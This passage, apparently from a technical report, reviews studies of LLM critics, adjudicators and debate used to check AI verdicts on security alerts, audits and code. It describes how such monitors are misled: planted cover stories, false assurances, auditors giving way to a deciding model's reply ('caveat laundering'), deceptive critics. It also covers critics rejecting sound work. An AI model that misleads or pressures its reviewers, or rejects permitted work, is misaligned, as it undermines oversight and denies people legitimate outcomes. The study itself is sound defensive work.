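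The system judges in turn whether the act meets the definition of the offence, whether something such as self-defence justified it, and whether the defendant can be held responsible. At each of these three stages, the model gives a provisional judgment. The same model, in the role of defence lawyer, then argues for the defendant or answers "no objection". Finally, the model judges again, accepting only defence points that fit the facts. An acquittal at any stage ends the case.

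With a small Qwen model, 16.69% of the innocent defendants received a guilty verdict. Jeong and Lee compare this with 82.93% for an earlier system, but that system was a different model, trained on other cases with artificially written innocent defendants. Their own Qwen model with the three stages and no lawyer is a fairer comparison. Its rate was 84.49%, so the drop is still large. The rate for Self-Refine was slightly higher, at 86.28%.

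The lawyer also raised the rate of false acquittals from 10% to 31% of guilty defendants. False guilty verdicts fell from 1,792 to 354 and false acquittals rose from 129 to 404, so the net correction is 1,438 − 275 = +1,163. That figure depends heavily on the share of defendants who were innocent, which was 62% here. If only 30 of 1,000 defendants were innocent, the same error rates would mean about 20 fewer wrongful convictions and about 207 more wrongful acquittals. Net correction turns negative when fewer than about 24% of defendants are innocent. An operator might still want the lawyer, because criminal law treats a wrongful conviction as far worse than a wrongful acquittal, but the argument would then rest on that weighting and not on accuracy.

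On a second collection, Jeong and Lee replaced the lawyer with an ordinary critic that checked the reasoning and had no side to argue.

| Arrangement | Innocent found guilty | Guilty found innocent |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 38.8% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary critic | 56.4% | 2.0% |
| Defence lawyer | 23.2% | 21.6% |

The ordinary critic was worse than no critic. Jeong and Lee argue that a model with no duty to look for doubt simply approves the account it reads. The lawyer gained 15.6 points on one measure but lost 19.6 on the other, so it moved the threshold for conviction more than it improved the judging. Jeong and Lee similarly call the verdicts fairer rather than sharper.

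The effect also varies a lot between models. On the main collection, adding the lawyer raised the share of innocent people a Llama model convicted from 36.7% to 46.4%, but barely changed the share for GPT-4.1 mini (59.7% to 58.5%). The results also depended on the lawyer's structure. When Jeong and Lee removed either the three stages or a preliminary step that lists who did what to whom and with what intent, the system acquitted more than 60% of the guilty.

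It therefore makes sense to instruct the critic to attack the verdict that the persuader wants, as long as the critic must argue from the record. AIDA's critic has milder instructions. It must not disagree by default and may endorse the verdict, but the bar for dismissing an alert is higher than the bar for escalating it.

The critic's prompt should also tell it to look for gaps. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that models had more trouble detecting missing premises than contradictions or inventions, and that detection depended on how the researchers worded the question. In Song's experiment, GPT-5.4 found 58% of the planted factual errors but only 21% of the places where a needed function was missing.

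### New evidence and the burden of proof

AIDA calls its first model the Strategist, its critic the Adversary and its adjudicator the Judge. A fourth role, the Executor, runs the searches and is an ordinary program without a language model. All four share a record called the ledger, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. The ledger contains every search result, proposed verdict and challenge, and distinguishes a search that failed from one that ran and found nothing. The Strategist can make up to five searches in a round, and the Judge can order up to three rounds.

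To escalate an alert, the Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity. To dismiss one, it needs either positive evidence that the activity was harmless or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the case, and a few searches that found nothing are not enough.

One alert concerned a mail account with seven successful logins in three minutes. The Strategist called this an attack, with 95% confidence, because no person logs in that fast. The Adversary objected that the record showed no failed logins and none from outside the company, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

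AIDA, also run with GPT-4.1 on the same 1,247 alerts, missed seven of the 225 attacks (3.1%). It escalated 230 alerts (18.4%), 12 of which were false alarms. The Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's verdicts and was right every time. The table compares these results with those of the two self-reviews. Some figures in its last two columns come from subtracting published counts.

| Review step | Corrected | Made wrong | Net correction | Attacks caught | False alarms |
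|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | 16 | 79 | −63 | −6 | +57 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 25 | 132 | −107 | −54 | +53 |
| AIDA's critic and adjudicator | 31 | 0 | +31 | 0 | −31 |

AIDA's review was clearly better, but all 31 reversals turned an escalation into a dismissal, so none of them caught an attack that the Strategist had missed. The Strategist had already proposed to escalate all 218 attacks that AIDA caught, along with 43 harmless alerts, so the fall in missed attacks from 40.4% to 3.1% happened before the critic was involved. When the Strategist proposed to dismiss the other seven attacks, the critic rated the strength of its own challenge at 0.2 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, which amounts to agreement.

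The improvement probably came from the Strategist's instructions. They tell the model that a missed attack is much worse than a false alarm, that it should try other searches when the first ones return little, and that a lack of further evidence doesn't make an alert harmless. Tsegai and colleagues didn't test these instructions separately, but they did remove roles one at a time on a sample of 300 alerts that included 54 attacks. The counts below follow from their published percentages.

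| Roles that remain | Attacks missed (of 54) | False alarms (of 246) | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model only | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| First model and critic, critic decides | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| First model and adjudicator, no critic | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

Removing the adjudicator, which gave the critic the last word, raised false alarms from one to nine. This was the only effect too large to put down to chance, and it is a good reason to keep the critic and adjudicator separate. Adding the critic to the other two roles more than doubled the tokens, removed three false alarms and let through two more attacks. These differences are too small to show that the critic helps or harms, so an operator who mainly fears missed attacks has no reason in this table to add one.

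The full system took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert, compared with under 2 cents for the cheapest standard method. At 10,000 alerts a day, the daily cost would be about $1,090, compared with about $160.

A critic limited to the existing record will miss whatever the first model failed to look for, as happened with the one attack that AIDA missed in its second test. A critic might be more useful if it could fetch evidence, but AIDA's has to rely on the Judge to order another round. In the main test, GPT-4.1 settled every alert in the first round. Other models used further rounds with mixed results. An open-weight OpenAI model corrected seven verdicts and introduced no errors, whereas a small Llama model corrected 18 verdicts but changed 33 correct ones to wrong ones. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) also found that an earlier opinion can sway a judge even when it can gather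 its own evidence.

The test of AIDA mostly measured whether a system recognises one kind of web scan, which limits what the results can show. Two of the monitoring software's rules, both triggered by faulty web requests, produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated only those alerts would have caught two more attacks than AIDA, with no false alarms. However, nobody would have known to write that filter in advance, and in a real company harmless requests would probably trigger the same rules. Results also depended on the underlying model. In the 300-alert sample, a small Qwen model matched GPT-4.1, while the small Llama model caught only five of the 54 attacks.

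The study included no persuader and mentions manipulated evidence only as a risk of real use. AIDA's standard of proof lets it dismiss an alert on positive evidence that the activity was harmless, and a persuader's cover story is meant to look like such evidence. The standard also needs to require that the evidence come from a source the persuader can't write to.

### Examiner, advocate, challenger and judge

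*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) proposes dividing the work of a model that grades computer code among four roles. A single model that collects facts, weighs them and then decides will tend to collect the facts that suit its verdict. In the proposed system, an examiner lists the facts and may not comment on quality. An advocate argues for the highest score that the list supports, and a challenger argues the other side. An adjudicator checks their claims against the list and decides. Fixed rules determine how much a defect matters, so the challenger has no say in it. For example, if the challenger proves that a program never releases the memory it takes, a rule caps the robustness score at 2 out of 5, however good the advocate's argument is.

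Wahi hasn't run this system and makes no claims about its performance. The closest measurement is of a single judge. When Wahi made it write its reasons before its score, its exact agreement with the reference scores rose from 42.6% (23 of 54 codebases) to 51.9% (28 of 54). This was a single run, and a model had supplied 39 of the reference scores. The change needs no extra resources, so it is worth making, but the evidence for it is weak.

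Pavlíček and colleagues tested a similar division of roles, which they call a Tribunal. An advocate and a challenger each submit quotations from a fixed set of evidence. A program confirms that every quotation is genuine, and an auditor states what each one establishes. The program accepts a quotation only if the auditor's reading agrees with how its proposer used it, and then derives the verdict by a fixed rule. If the program accepts no quotations, the Tribunal abstains.

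On 300 real-world claims, the smallest judge, a model with 9 billion parameters, was right about 186 when it worked alone. The Tribunal alone was right about at most 164, because it abstained on almost half. It did better as a second stage, where its verdict replaced the judge's whenever it reached one. Together they got 195 right, nine more than the judge got alone. Across all the judges tested, the Tribunal overturned four or five of every hundred correct verdicts. At that rate, it would have overturned about eight correct verdicts here and corrected roughly 17 wrong ones.

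The researchers also asked the original judge five times, with the evidence in a different order each time, and took the majority answer. This cost about the same and gave 196 correct verdicts. On honest evidence, the extra roles helped no more than repetition. They might help more against persuasion, since a misleading text could easily cause the same error in all five readings, but this experiment included no attempts to mislead the judge.

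### A specification for one critic

The specification below combines the best-supported parts and adds the condition about sources. It assumes that a person will review the case afterwards.

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The case file, with a label on each item showing who could have written or altered it. The proposed verdict and the records cited for it. A list of all searches, including those that failed or found nothing. The critic does not receive the first model's reasoning or its confidence. |
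| Question | For a proposed clearance: "What supports this verdict apart from material that an interested party could have written? What contradicts it? Which missing record could change it?" For a proposed rejection: "Which evidence about this particular case supports it?" |
| Required evidence | Each objection quotes a record, and a program checks that the quotation is genuine. An objection about a missing record names the record and states which result would change the verdict. |
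| Permitted outputs | "No objection", "contradicted", "unsupported" or "record missing", with reasons written before the label. The critic can't issue a verdict of its own. |
| Disagreement | A program fetches any missing record that it can reach, once. An adjudicator from a separate session then rules on the objection. It may turn a rejection into a clearance only on evidence from outside the persuader's control. If an objection to a clearance remains open, a fixed rule blocks the clearance and sends the case to the human reviewer without a recommended verdict. |

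In the case of the alert with a plausible innocent explanation in a field that the attacker controls, the first model proposes "benign" and cites that field. The critic returns "record missing", because nothing else explains the activity, and names the company's register of planned maintenance as the record to check. If the register contains a matching entry, the clearance can stand. Otherwise, the case goes to the reviewer with the objection attached, however convincing the explanation sounds.

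The fixed rule follows Wahi's practice of letting a mechanical rejection override a model's approval, but never the reverse. It causes more false rejections, especially where honest people often have no outside record to point to. Labelling also takes work, and a wrong label would let a persuader's text count as independent evidence.

Nobody has tested this combination. Before relying on it, an operator should run it on cases with known verdicts, including some with persuasive text, and count how many wrong verdicts it corrects and how many right ones it spoils, separately for clearances and rejections. The operator should also run the same cases through two cheaper alternatives, a majority vote of five readings and a first model with a lower threshold for raising the alarm. Another useful check, from Pavlíček and colleagues, is to remove the decisive evidence and see whether the system still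 reaches a verdict. Theirs did so on 7% to 14% of claims.

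## How a critic is talked round, misleads or rejects too much

The critic specified above doesn't see the first model's reasoning and has to quote a record for every objection, but it can still fail in several ways. It can check a verdict only on the first model's terms, withdraw a good objection when the judged party answers it, overturn a correct verdict with a bad objection, or reject sound work. Each fault needs its own measurement, because a remedy for one can worsen another. For example, a critic told to keep its objections when the judged party replies will also keep the mistaken ones.

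### Accepting the first model's framing

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed with it. Hidden tests or an answer key established whether the solution was correct. Most critics seldom rejected correct solutions, but all of them endorsed many wrong ones. The percentages below are calculated from the published shares of right and wrong reviews.

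| Proposer and critic | Task | Wrong solutions endorsed | Right solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Puzzles | 22% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Puzzles | 51% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Programming | 27% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Programming | 53% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 37% | 16% |

The two puzzle rows rest on fewer than 50 wrong solutions each, so their first percentages are rough.

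The researchers then had Claude Opus classify reviews by four of these five critics. In 95–100% of the correct reviews, the critic redid the work, for example by deriving the puzzle's rule from the examples or tracing the code. In 85–100% of the reviews that endorsed a wrong solution, the critic accepted the proposer's rule, or its account of what the output should be, and checked the solution against that instead of against the task. In a pilot with maths problems, a solver made a doubtful assumption about how 25 students could be grouped and got 300. The critic confirmed the arithmetic and endorsed the wrong answer.

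Claude Opus had different instructions for labelling right and wrong reviews, so it knew the outcome of each one, and no person checked its labels. Anyone who knows that an endorsement was wrong can usually find an assumption the critic should have questioned. The 85–100% figure therefore describes what these failures look like better than it measures their cause.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, have firmer evidence about the cause because they wrote the claims that the reviewing model read. Their models audited C and C++ functions for security flaws alongside notes from an analysis tool, some of which were false. A false assurance described a safety check that the code didn't make, and a false alarm described a check as missing when it was there. The researchers compared each kind with true notes about the same operations, using eleven model set-ups and 16,572 audits in all.

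False assurances lowered the share of real flaws found by 13 to 19 percentage points for four of the seven models in the main replication. False alarms didn't significantly lower accuracy for any model and sometimes raised it, because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. DeepSeek's chat model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. But when the researchers asked it in a separate call to check each claim against the code, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms.

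A proposed clearance is also an assurance that somebody has looked and found nothing wrong, which gives the critic a reason to stop looking. If the critic does stop, it misses the same cases as the first model, and the joint miss rate hardly improves. The effect isn't universal. Alibaba's qwen-plus disputed false assurances slightly more often than false alarms. False assurances didn't hurt its performance on the first set of functions, but it did 11 points worse with them on a later set.

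Adding more critics of the same kind doesn't reliably help. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, had three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat play a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert, and decide whether a claim followed from a fixed set of evidence. They answered separately, read each other's arguments and answered again. The panel was reliably better than a single smaller model on two of six test collections and reliably worse on one. The other three were inconclusive. The differences ranged from 8.5 points better to 4.4 points worse. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of debate, because the panel and the single judge used different models.

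Ji measured how far each second-round argument departed in meaning from everything the panel had already said, and the median was 0.07, where 0 means no departure. The first speaker tended to pull the panel towards the answer that speaker's role favoured. On a collection of scientific claims, changing only the speaking order moved accuracy between 73% and 81%. When the panel and the single judge disagreed, the panel was right 54% of the time on one collection, 50% on another and 30% on a third. Ji also rewrote the three roles' prompts, but the panel got 49 of 120 test items wrong under every version. The agents had only the evidence they started with, so discussion could change how strictly they read it but couldn't add to it.

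An operator can spot borrowed framing in the log when the critic cites the same records as the first model, repeats its description of the case and makes no checks of its own. A simple measure is the share of the critic's endorsements that include at least one check the first model hadn't made. The operator can also test the critic by giving it the same evidence twice, once with "benign" as the proposed verdict and once with "attack". A critic that endorses both is following the proposal, however convincing its reasons sound.

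Telling the critic to be careful is a weak remedy. Liu and Gao chose an instruction that presented each assurance as a claim still to be verified. It raised accuracy under false assurances from 64% to 82% on the functions they had used to choose it, but only from 38% to 45% on new ones, a gain that could be due to chance. Printing the line of code that contradicted the note had no effect.

Checking each claim in a separate call and then showing the auditor which claims the code contradicted worked better. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. Qwen-plus gained half as much, and its gain could be due to chance. In earlier trials, hiding the refuted claims had helped less than showing them as refuted.

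For a security alert, the equivalent would be to break the proposed verdict into claims, such as "this was planned maintenance", and check each one against a record before the critic judges the whole verdict. This will probably work less well than it does for code, because a function contains everything needed to refute a false note about it, while an alert's file may contain nothing that refutes the attacker's story.

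Isolation can also lower accuracy. On one of Ji's collections, agents that could read the previous round were right 83.6% of the time, compared with 78.8% for agents that couldn't. Giving the critic a separate context, as AIDA does, may keep out some useful information along with the framing.

### Giving way to a reply

A critic that finds the right objection may still abandon it. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a May 2026 blog post from Strange Loop Canon, describes an experiment in which one model made a decision and justified it in writing, and a second model audited the decision. The 150 cases concerned purchasing, exceptions to access rules and the disclosures that accompany a new AI model. In every case, the deciding model had some evidence but not enough to satisfy the policy, so the auditor should not have approved the decision. The auditor first gave a private verdict. In most versions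 of the experiment, the deciding model could then reply before the auditor gave a final verdict.

In one case, an AI model had passed its overall test but performed badly for a group of small-business users. The policy treated such a weakness as serious unless the developer had disclosed it or an approved measure covered it. The auditor noticed the weakness straight away. The deciding model's reply contained a request that the auditor leave it to follow-up testing, but no further evidence.

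The main measure counts cases in which the auditor first objected, the reply contained no new admissible evidence, and the final verdict was still "compliant" or "compliant with caveats". This happened in 12% of cases, and in 4% when the auditor was also reminded to stay independent and not to accept confidence or polish in place of evidence. In the 25 cases without a reply, the auditor never passed the decision.

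The comparison suggests that the replies caused the reversals, but 25 cases is a small sample. If the true reversal rate without a reply were also 12%, 25 cases would include no reversals about 4% of the time (0.88²⁵ ≈ 0.04). A neutral reply, like the neutral filler in a persuasion test, would have been a better control.

The benefit of the reminder is less certain. The post doesn't give group sizes. If half of the 150 cases had the reminder, 12% and 4% would be nine cases and three, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. Every case was unsupported by design, so the experiment can't show whether the reminder would make an auditor reject a good correction.

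When this happens, the auditor's first objection reappears in the final report as a caveat, although no new evidence was added to the file in between. Strange Loop Canon calls this "caveat laundering". A program can look for it by comparing the evidence lists at the first and final verdicts and flagging any case where the verdict changed but the list did not.

With the reminder in place, all the remaining failures concerned AI model disclosures. They were most common when the auditor had the raw evidence and the deciding model could read the auditor's full reasons, and so could aim its reply at the question the auditor had left open. An operator could therefore tell the judged party which record is missing, so that it can answer the objection fairly, without revealing how the critic weighed the rest.

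A reply may also help the judge less than it seems to. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a further round of argument between proposer and critic left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged in the three pairings where debate helped. For the weakest judge, it turned 104 rejections into endorsements and only 28 endorsements into rejections, with almost no change in accuracy. But those judges could already see the whole problem. A supplier or an employee may have a document that nobody else has, and the judge will never see it if the system allows no reply.

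### No reversal without new evidence

Strange Loop Canon suggests a rule for replies. If the auditor has objected that a required point is unsupported, the verdict can't become "compliant" until the judged party supplies admissible evidence for that point or the auditor withdraws the requirement and explains why.

The blog's author then argues that the rule is too strict, because the operator would have to foresee everything that might matter, which removes much of the benefit of using a language model. A new argument from known facts can be a good reason to change a verdict. It may also be unclear what counts as new, since the same facts can support a new analysis.

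The supplier whose report omits a failed inspection is a useful test. Say the critic objects that the file lacks the result of the twelfth inspection, and consider four possible replies:

| Supplier's reply | Result under the rule | Is that right? |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a certificate for the twelfth inspection | The verdict can change | Yes, if the inspecting body confirms the certificate |
| Promises to send the result later and stresses its good record | The verdict stands | Yes |
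| Points out that the result is on page 40 and the critic missed it | The verdict stands, because nothing is new | No |
| Argues that the contract requires only eleven inspections | The verdict stands unless the auditor withdraws the requirement | It depends on the contract |

The rule works well against empty promises, the kind of reply that moved the auditors in the experiment. The author's objection holds for page 40, where the rule would lock in the critic's mistake. This is fairly easy to fix by having a program fetch the page and a fresh session that hasn't read the reply check whether the page contains the result.

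The argument about the contract is harder to handle. The rule's exception lets the auditor accept it, but a persuaded auditor can write a reason for withdrawing a requirement as easily as one for clearing the case. Letting the auditor apply the exception therefore removes much of the rule's protection. It would be safer to let only the human reviewer withdraw a requirement.

With these changes, a confirmed record, whether new or overlooked, can reverse a verdict automatically, while an argument alone sends the case, with the original objection attached, to a person. Honest parties with a good argument but no document will wait longer, and reviewers will have more to read. The definition of "admissible" also has to exclude documents that the judged party could have written or altered. Nobody has tested the original rule or this revision.

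### Overturning a right verdict

A critic can also do harm by persuading. In *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge*, Ming, Ke and colleagues (2025) had models answer questions, read a critique and decide whether to change their answers. They instructed the models to change an answer only when the critique justified it. One type of critic found fault with every answer, right or wrong. It gave no reasons, invented support or quoted real web pages that favoured a different answer.

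Criticism without reasons lowered GPT-4o's score on a set of school science questions from 96.5% to 76.0%, and criticism with invented support lowered it to 54.6%. With invented support, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini, which is trained to reason step by step, fell only from 97.6% to 95.4%. The researchers also published how often each model corrected a wrong answer after criticism, so the net correction can be calculated. The table shows it per 1,000 questions for the critic that always objected and invented its support.

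| Answering model and questions | Corrected | Made wrong | Net correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, school science | 20 | 439 | −419 |
| o4-mini, school science | 8 | 30 | −22 |
| GPT-4o, graduate-level science | 174 | 276 | −102 |
| o4-mini, graduate-level science | 99 | 109 | −10 |

The table is mainly useful for comparing how well the models resisted a critic that objects to everything, since nobody would deploy such a critic. On the school questions, GPT-4o gave up 45% of its right answers and o4-mini gave up 3%. Even o4-mini, the more resistant model, gave up 16% on the graduate-level questions, and hard questions are where an operator would most want a critic.

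Real sources were harder to dismiss than invented ones. Critiques that quoted web pages cut accuracy by more than 50% for most of the models, though not for o4-mini. The researchers chose questions where a search reliably found support for another answer, so the result doesn't apply to questions with a settled answer. On some of the questions they used, changing the answer may have been reasonable.

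A more capable critic was more misleading. A Qwen model's score on the school questions fell from 95.3% to 68.0% when another copy of itself supplied invented criticism, and to 60.4% when GPT-4.1 did. This is a drawback of choosing a capable critic, although such a critic should also be wrong less often. All the models in the study date from April 2025 or earlier. *When collaboration fails* (Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues, 2026) reports that one persuasive agent arguing for wrong answers in a group debate lowered accuracy by 10–40%, and that adding agents or rounds didn't reliably help.

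A persuader can exploit this weakness without convincing the first model. If the first model rightly flags an attack but the critic accepts the innocent explanation in the file, the critic will present that explanation to the adjudicator as an objection, in its own words and with its own authority. In AIDA's main test, all the correct reversals changed a verdict from attack to innocent, but the logs contained no planted explanations.

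Critics also make convincing mistakes on their own. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 65–85% of the wrongful objections to correct code rested on a faulty trace of what the program would do. One critic left out a step that updated a counter, found that its result didn't match the expected output, and repeated the same trace after the proposer pointed out the omission. Another objected to a 7 in a puzzle grid where the proposer had written a 6. Critics rarely invented objections to puzzle solutions, probably because the worked examples would have exposed them. With code, a judge that doesn't run the program can easily accept a false trace.

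Running the code would expose the faulty trace, and the program that checks the critic's quotations would expose the misread grid. Neither check will catch an objection that quotes a real record but draws the wrong conclusion from it. The best protection against such objections is to stop the first model from revising its own verdict under criticism and to keep the rule that only outside evidence can turn a rejection into a clearance.

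Over four rounds of criticism, GPT-4o and the Qwen model often switched from a right answer to a wrong one and back, while o4-mini mostly kept its answer. If a verdict alternates like this, there is no more reason to trust the last version than the one before it, and the case should go to a person.

### Rejecting sound work

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that a detailed account of the first model's work could make a critic too suspicious, although people who design these systems often worry that it will make the critic too trusting. Five models checked restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements, such as price, food and service. Each of the 19 tasks had a correct recommendation and a faulty one that broke exactly one requirement, and the page always included a customer review that exposed the fault. The study varied the account of the work that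 came with the recommendation, from none to a step-by-step record that included a claim to have double-checked the requirement the faulty restaurant broke.

Across 4,551 judgments, the models caught at least 99% of the faulty recommendations at every level of detail, but false rejections rose steeply for three of the five. The researchers also tested whether it helped to label each customer review with the restaurant it described.

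| Sound recommendations rejected | No labels, no account | No labels, fullest account | Labels, no account | Labels, fullest account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |

The rates for the other two models, both versions of Claude Opus, rose only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37% without labels, and these increases could be due to chance.

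To find out whether the models had become worse at judging or merely stricter, Chen and colleagues used signal detection theory, a method from psychology. Let *B* be the share of bad cases that a judge rejects and *S* the share of sound cases it rejects. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. Then:

sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*B*) − *z*(*S*)

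criterion: *c* = −½ [*z*(*B*) + *z*(*S*)]

A higher *d′* means that the judge tells bad cases from sound ones better, and a lower *c* means that it rejects more readily. Without labels, going from no account to the fullest one raised the average share of sound recommendations rejected from 39% to 60%, while *c* fell from −0.94 to −1.58 and *d′* went from 2.42 to 2.68. On these figures, the models became stricter without getting worse at telling bad cases from sound ones. The evidence from *d′* is weaker than it looks, though, because when a judge catches nearly every bad case, *d′* depends heavily on the adjustment that the formula needs for rates close to 100%.

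The models' stated reasons help explain the strictness. Without labels, the reason given for about 60% of the false rejections was that it was hard to tell which restaurant a review described. Labels eliminated that reason. In about half of the false rejections that remained, the models treated a requirement as failed because no review confirmed it.

Some of these rejections are defensible. The models had instructions to verify claims against the evidence, but the unlabelled evidence didn't allow it, and they could answer only "accept" or "reject". A critic that could answer "unsupported" or "record missing" could have described the problem accurately. But those answers also block a clearance, so the same sound cases would still go to the human reviewer, though with a better explanation.

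The review that disproved the false account was always visible, so the study can't show that a false account never hides a fault. Liu and Gao's auditors did believe false assurances and miss real flaws. The most likely reason for the difference is that a single line exposed each faulty restaurant, while the code auditors had to work out that a safety check was missing. The source of the claim may matter too. Chen and colleagues told their models that the assistant was sometimes wrong, while the notes on the code came from an analysis tool. A persuader's cover story is more like the code case, because the file seldom contains a line that refutes it.

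Over-rejection does more harm when most cases are sound. Chen and colleagues calculate that if half of the cases are faulty, a detailed account is worth using only when a missed fault does about 15 times as much harm as a false rejection. If only one case in ten is faulty and the error rates stay the same, a missed fault must do about 135 times as much harm.

A critic's confidence may not reveal that it has wrongly rejected a recommendation. Qwen3-Next-80B's average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one. Gemma's confidence was about 16 points lower for wrong rejections. To detect over-rejection, an operator has to mix cases known to be sound into the queue and count how many the critic rejects. The critic's reasons are also worth reading. If many amount to "not confirmed", the critic either lacks a record it needs or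 requires more proof than is available in sound cases.

Labelling evidence with its subject is easy, and it cut false rejections by 21 to 32 points for the three susceptible models when they were given the fullest account. The results also support withholding the first model's description of its own diligence from the critic. The accounts in this experiment were only claims of having checked, written from a template, so the results don't count against giving the critic a real log of the searches.

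The right amount of scepticism in a judge's instructions has to be found separately for each model. The original instructions in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* warned the judge that proposers defend their own work and told it to build its own proof. In one case, the judge invented a bug and overruled a proposer and critic who had both correctly said that a program worked. Removing the sceptical passages raised one Qwen judge's macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong solutions) from 0.69 to 0.77 when it heard only from the proposer. The same change lowered a gpt-oss judge's score from 0.79 to 0.73 when it heard both sides, partly because more of its verdicts became unreadable.

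### When both sides argue

Persuasive skill can also help a judge reach the right verdict. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving and colleagues proposed having two capable models argue in front of a weaker judge. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than a true one when an able opponent is looking for the flaw. If so, a judge may do better with two skilled advocates than with two poor ones, and much better than with only one skilled advocate.

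In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that more persuasive debaters led judges to more truthful answers about a passage that only the debaters could read. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that debate had a weak effect or none in tasks where the judge could see all the relevant information. Both studies used models that are now outdated, but the contrast between them suggests that part of the benefit of debate comes from advocates giving the judge evidence that it lacked.

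*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports 2026 results for judges that can see everything. In three of five model pairings, a judge that heard both a critic and the proposer's defence scored 14 to 16 points higher on macro-F1 than a judge that heard only the defence. One of the 14-point gains shrank to 7 with simpler instructions. The other two pairings showed no detectable gain. The improvement came mostly from rejecting wrong solutions, and false rejections hardly rose.

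The researchers identify two conditions for a gain. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's objection instead of treating it as one more opinion. Neither condition held where debate failed. In the correct verdicts that the researchers sampled, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking 82% of the time without a critic but only 31% of the time with one. In one case, the critic correctly warned that a program would fail when the input was zero. The judge replied with a table showing that the program handled zero as a special case, but the program contained no such step. The two conditions rest on only five pairings, so they are a plausible hypothesis, not an established rule.

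Eloquence contributed little to the gain, since the critic's opening statement produced all of it and further rounds added nothing measurable. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second proposer's defence did not produce the gain. Using a better judge did almost as well as adding a critic. The smaller Qwen judge scored 0.69 without a critic and 0.83 with one, while the larger one scored 0.81 without a critic and 0.84 with one. An operator who can afford the larger model as the judge may therefore not need the debate.

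None of these models stood to gain from a wrong verdict. The proposer defended an answer it had worked out itself, and the critic was free to agree. A persuader makes the contest less even because it has written part of the evidence, so the critic's access to independent records should matter more than its skill in argument.

Before using a debate, an operator can test both conditions on a few hundred cases with known verdicts, some of which contain persuasive text. The critic should classify those cases better than the adjudicator alone, and the adjudicator's log should show that it looked up the records behind each objection. If either test fails, more rounds of argument are unlikely to help.

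## Setting up human review of each case

Under several of the rules proposed for the critic, the case goes to a person. This adds protection only if that person can reach a different conclusion from the models, which depends partly on what the person reads first and how many cases they have to finish in a day.

### One case, step by step

The reviewer needs enough knowledge of the field to overturn a verdict and the authority to do so. Their pay and targets shouldn't depend on closing cases quickly, because accepting the model's verdict is nearly always the quickest way to finish. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, gave security analysts at a university an AI assistant that investigated alerts and drafted reports. They offered it only to the more experienced analysts, who seemed less likely to miss a mistake in a draft.

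The reviewer first sees the evidence, with each item labelled to show who could have written or altered it. The AI's verdict and the critic's objection stay hidden at this stage because they may repeat the persuader's story. The reviewer then enters a provisional verdict ("clear", "reject" or "undecided") and names the record it is based on. Experiments are needed to test whether this makes reviewers more accurate, but the operator needs the entry anyway, because without it the log would look the same whether the reviewer checked the case and agreed with the AI or just copied its answer.

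Next, the system shows the AI's verdict and the critic's objection together, since either one alone would push the reviewer in one direction. If the reviewer's provisional verdict matches the AI's and no objection is open, the reviewer confirms the verdict. Otherwise, the reviewer looks up the disputed record and decides again.

Starting from the evidence is slow and tempts people to redo the whole job. In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), people overseeing an AI that graded tests were mostly inclined to grade the tests themselves. This used up much of the time the AI should have saved, and they disliked the work. Some preferred to look for points the AI had awarded without justification, or to check only critical cases, such as when a few missing points would make a student fail. A reviewer of verdicts can have the similarly narrow task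 of looking for independent support for the verdict. This may take only a minute if, for example, the company's maintenance register confirms the innocent explanation for an alert.

The reviewer may change the verdict, order a missing record or withdraw a requirement that doesn't apply to the case, but may not alter the evidence or earlier entries in the log. A good argument can persuade a reviewer too, so a reviewer who clears a case despite an open objection should have to cite a record the persuader doesn't control. If there is no such record and the reviewer still finds the argument convincing, a second person should decide after reading the evidence but not the first reviewer's reasons.

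Individual cases should have no fixed time limit, and reviewers must be able to give "undecided" as a final answer. A reviewer who is running late and must choose between "clear" and "reject" will probably repeat the AI's verdict.

The log keeps the reviewer's provisional verdict, the AI's verdict, the objection, the final verdict and the record that decided it. The operator can use it to count how often reviewers first disagreed with the AI and how often they changed their minds after reading its reasons. If reviewers initially reject 30 cases that the AI cleared, then accept the AI's verdict in 24 of them, the log doesn't show whether the AI corrected hasty judgements or passed on a persuader's story. But 24 cases are few enough for a second reviewer to read.

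### Which cases a person should read

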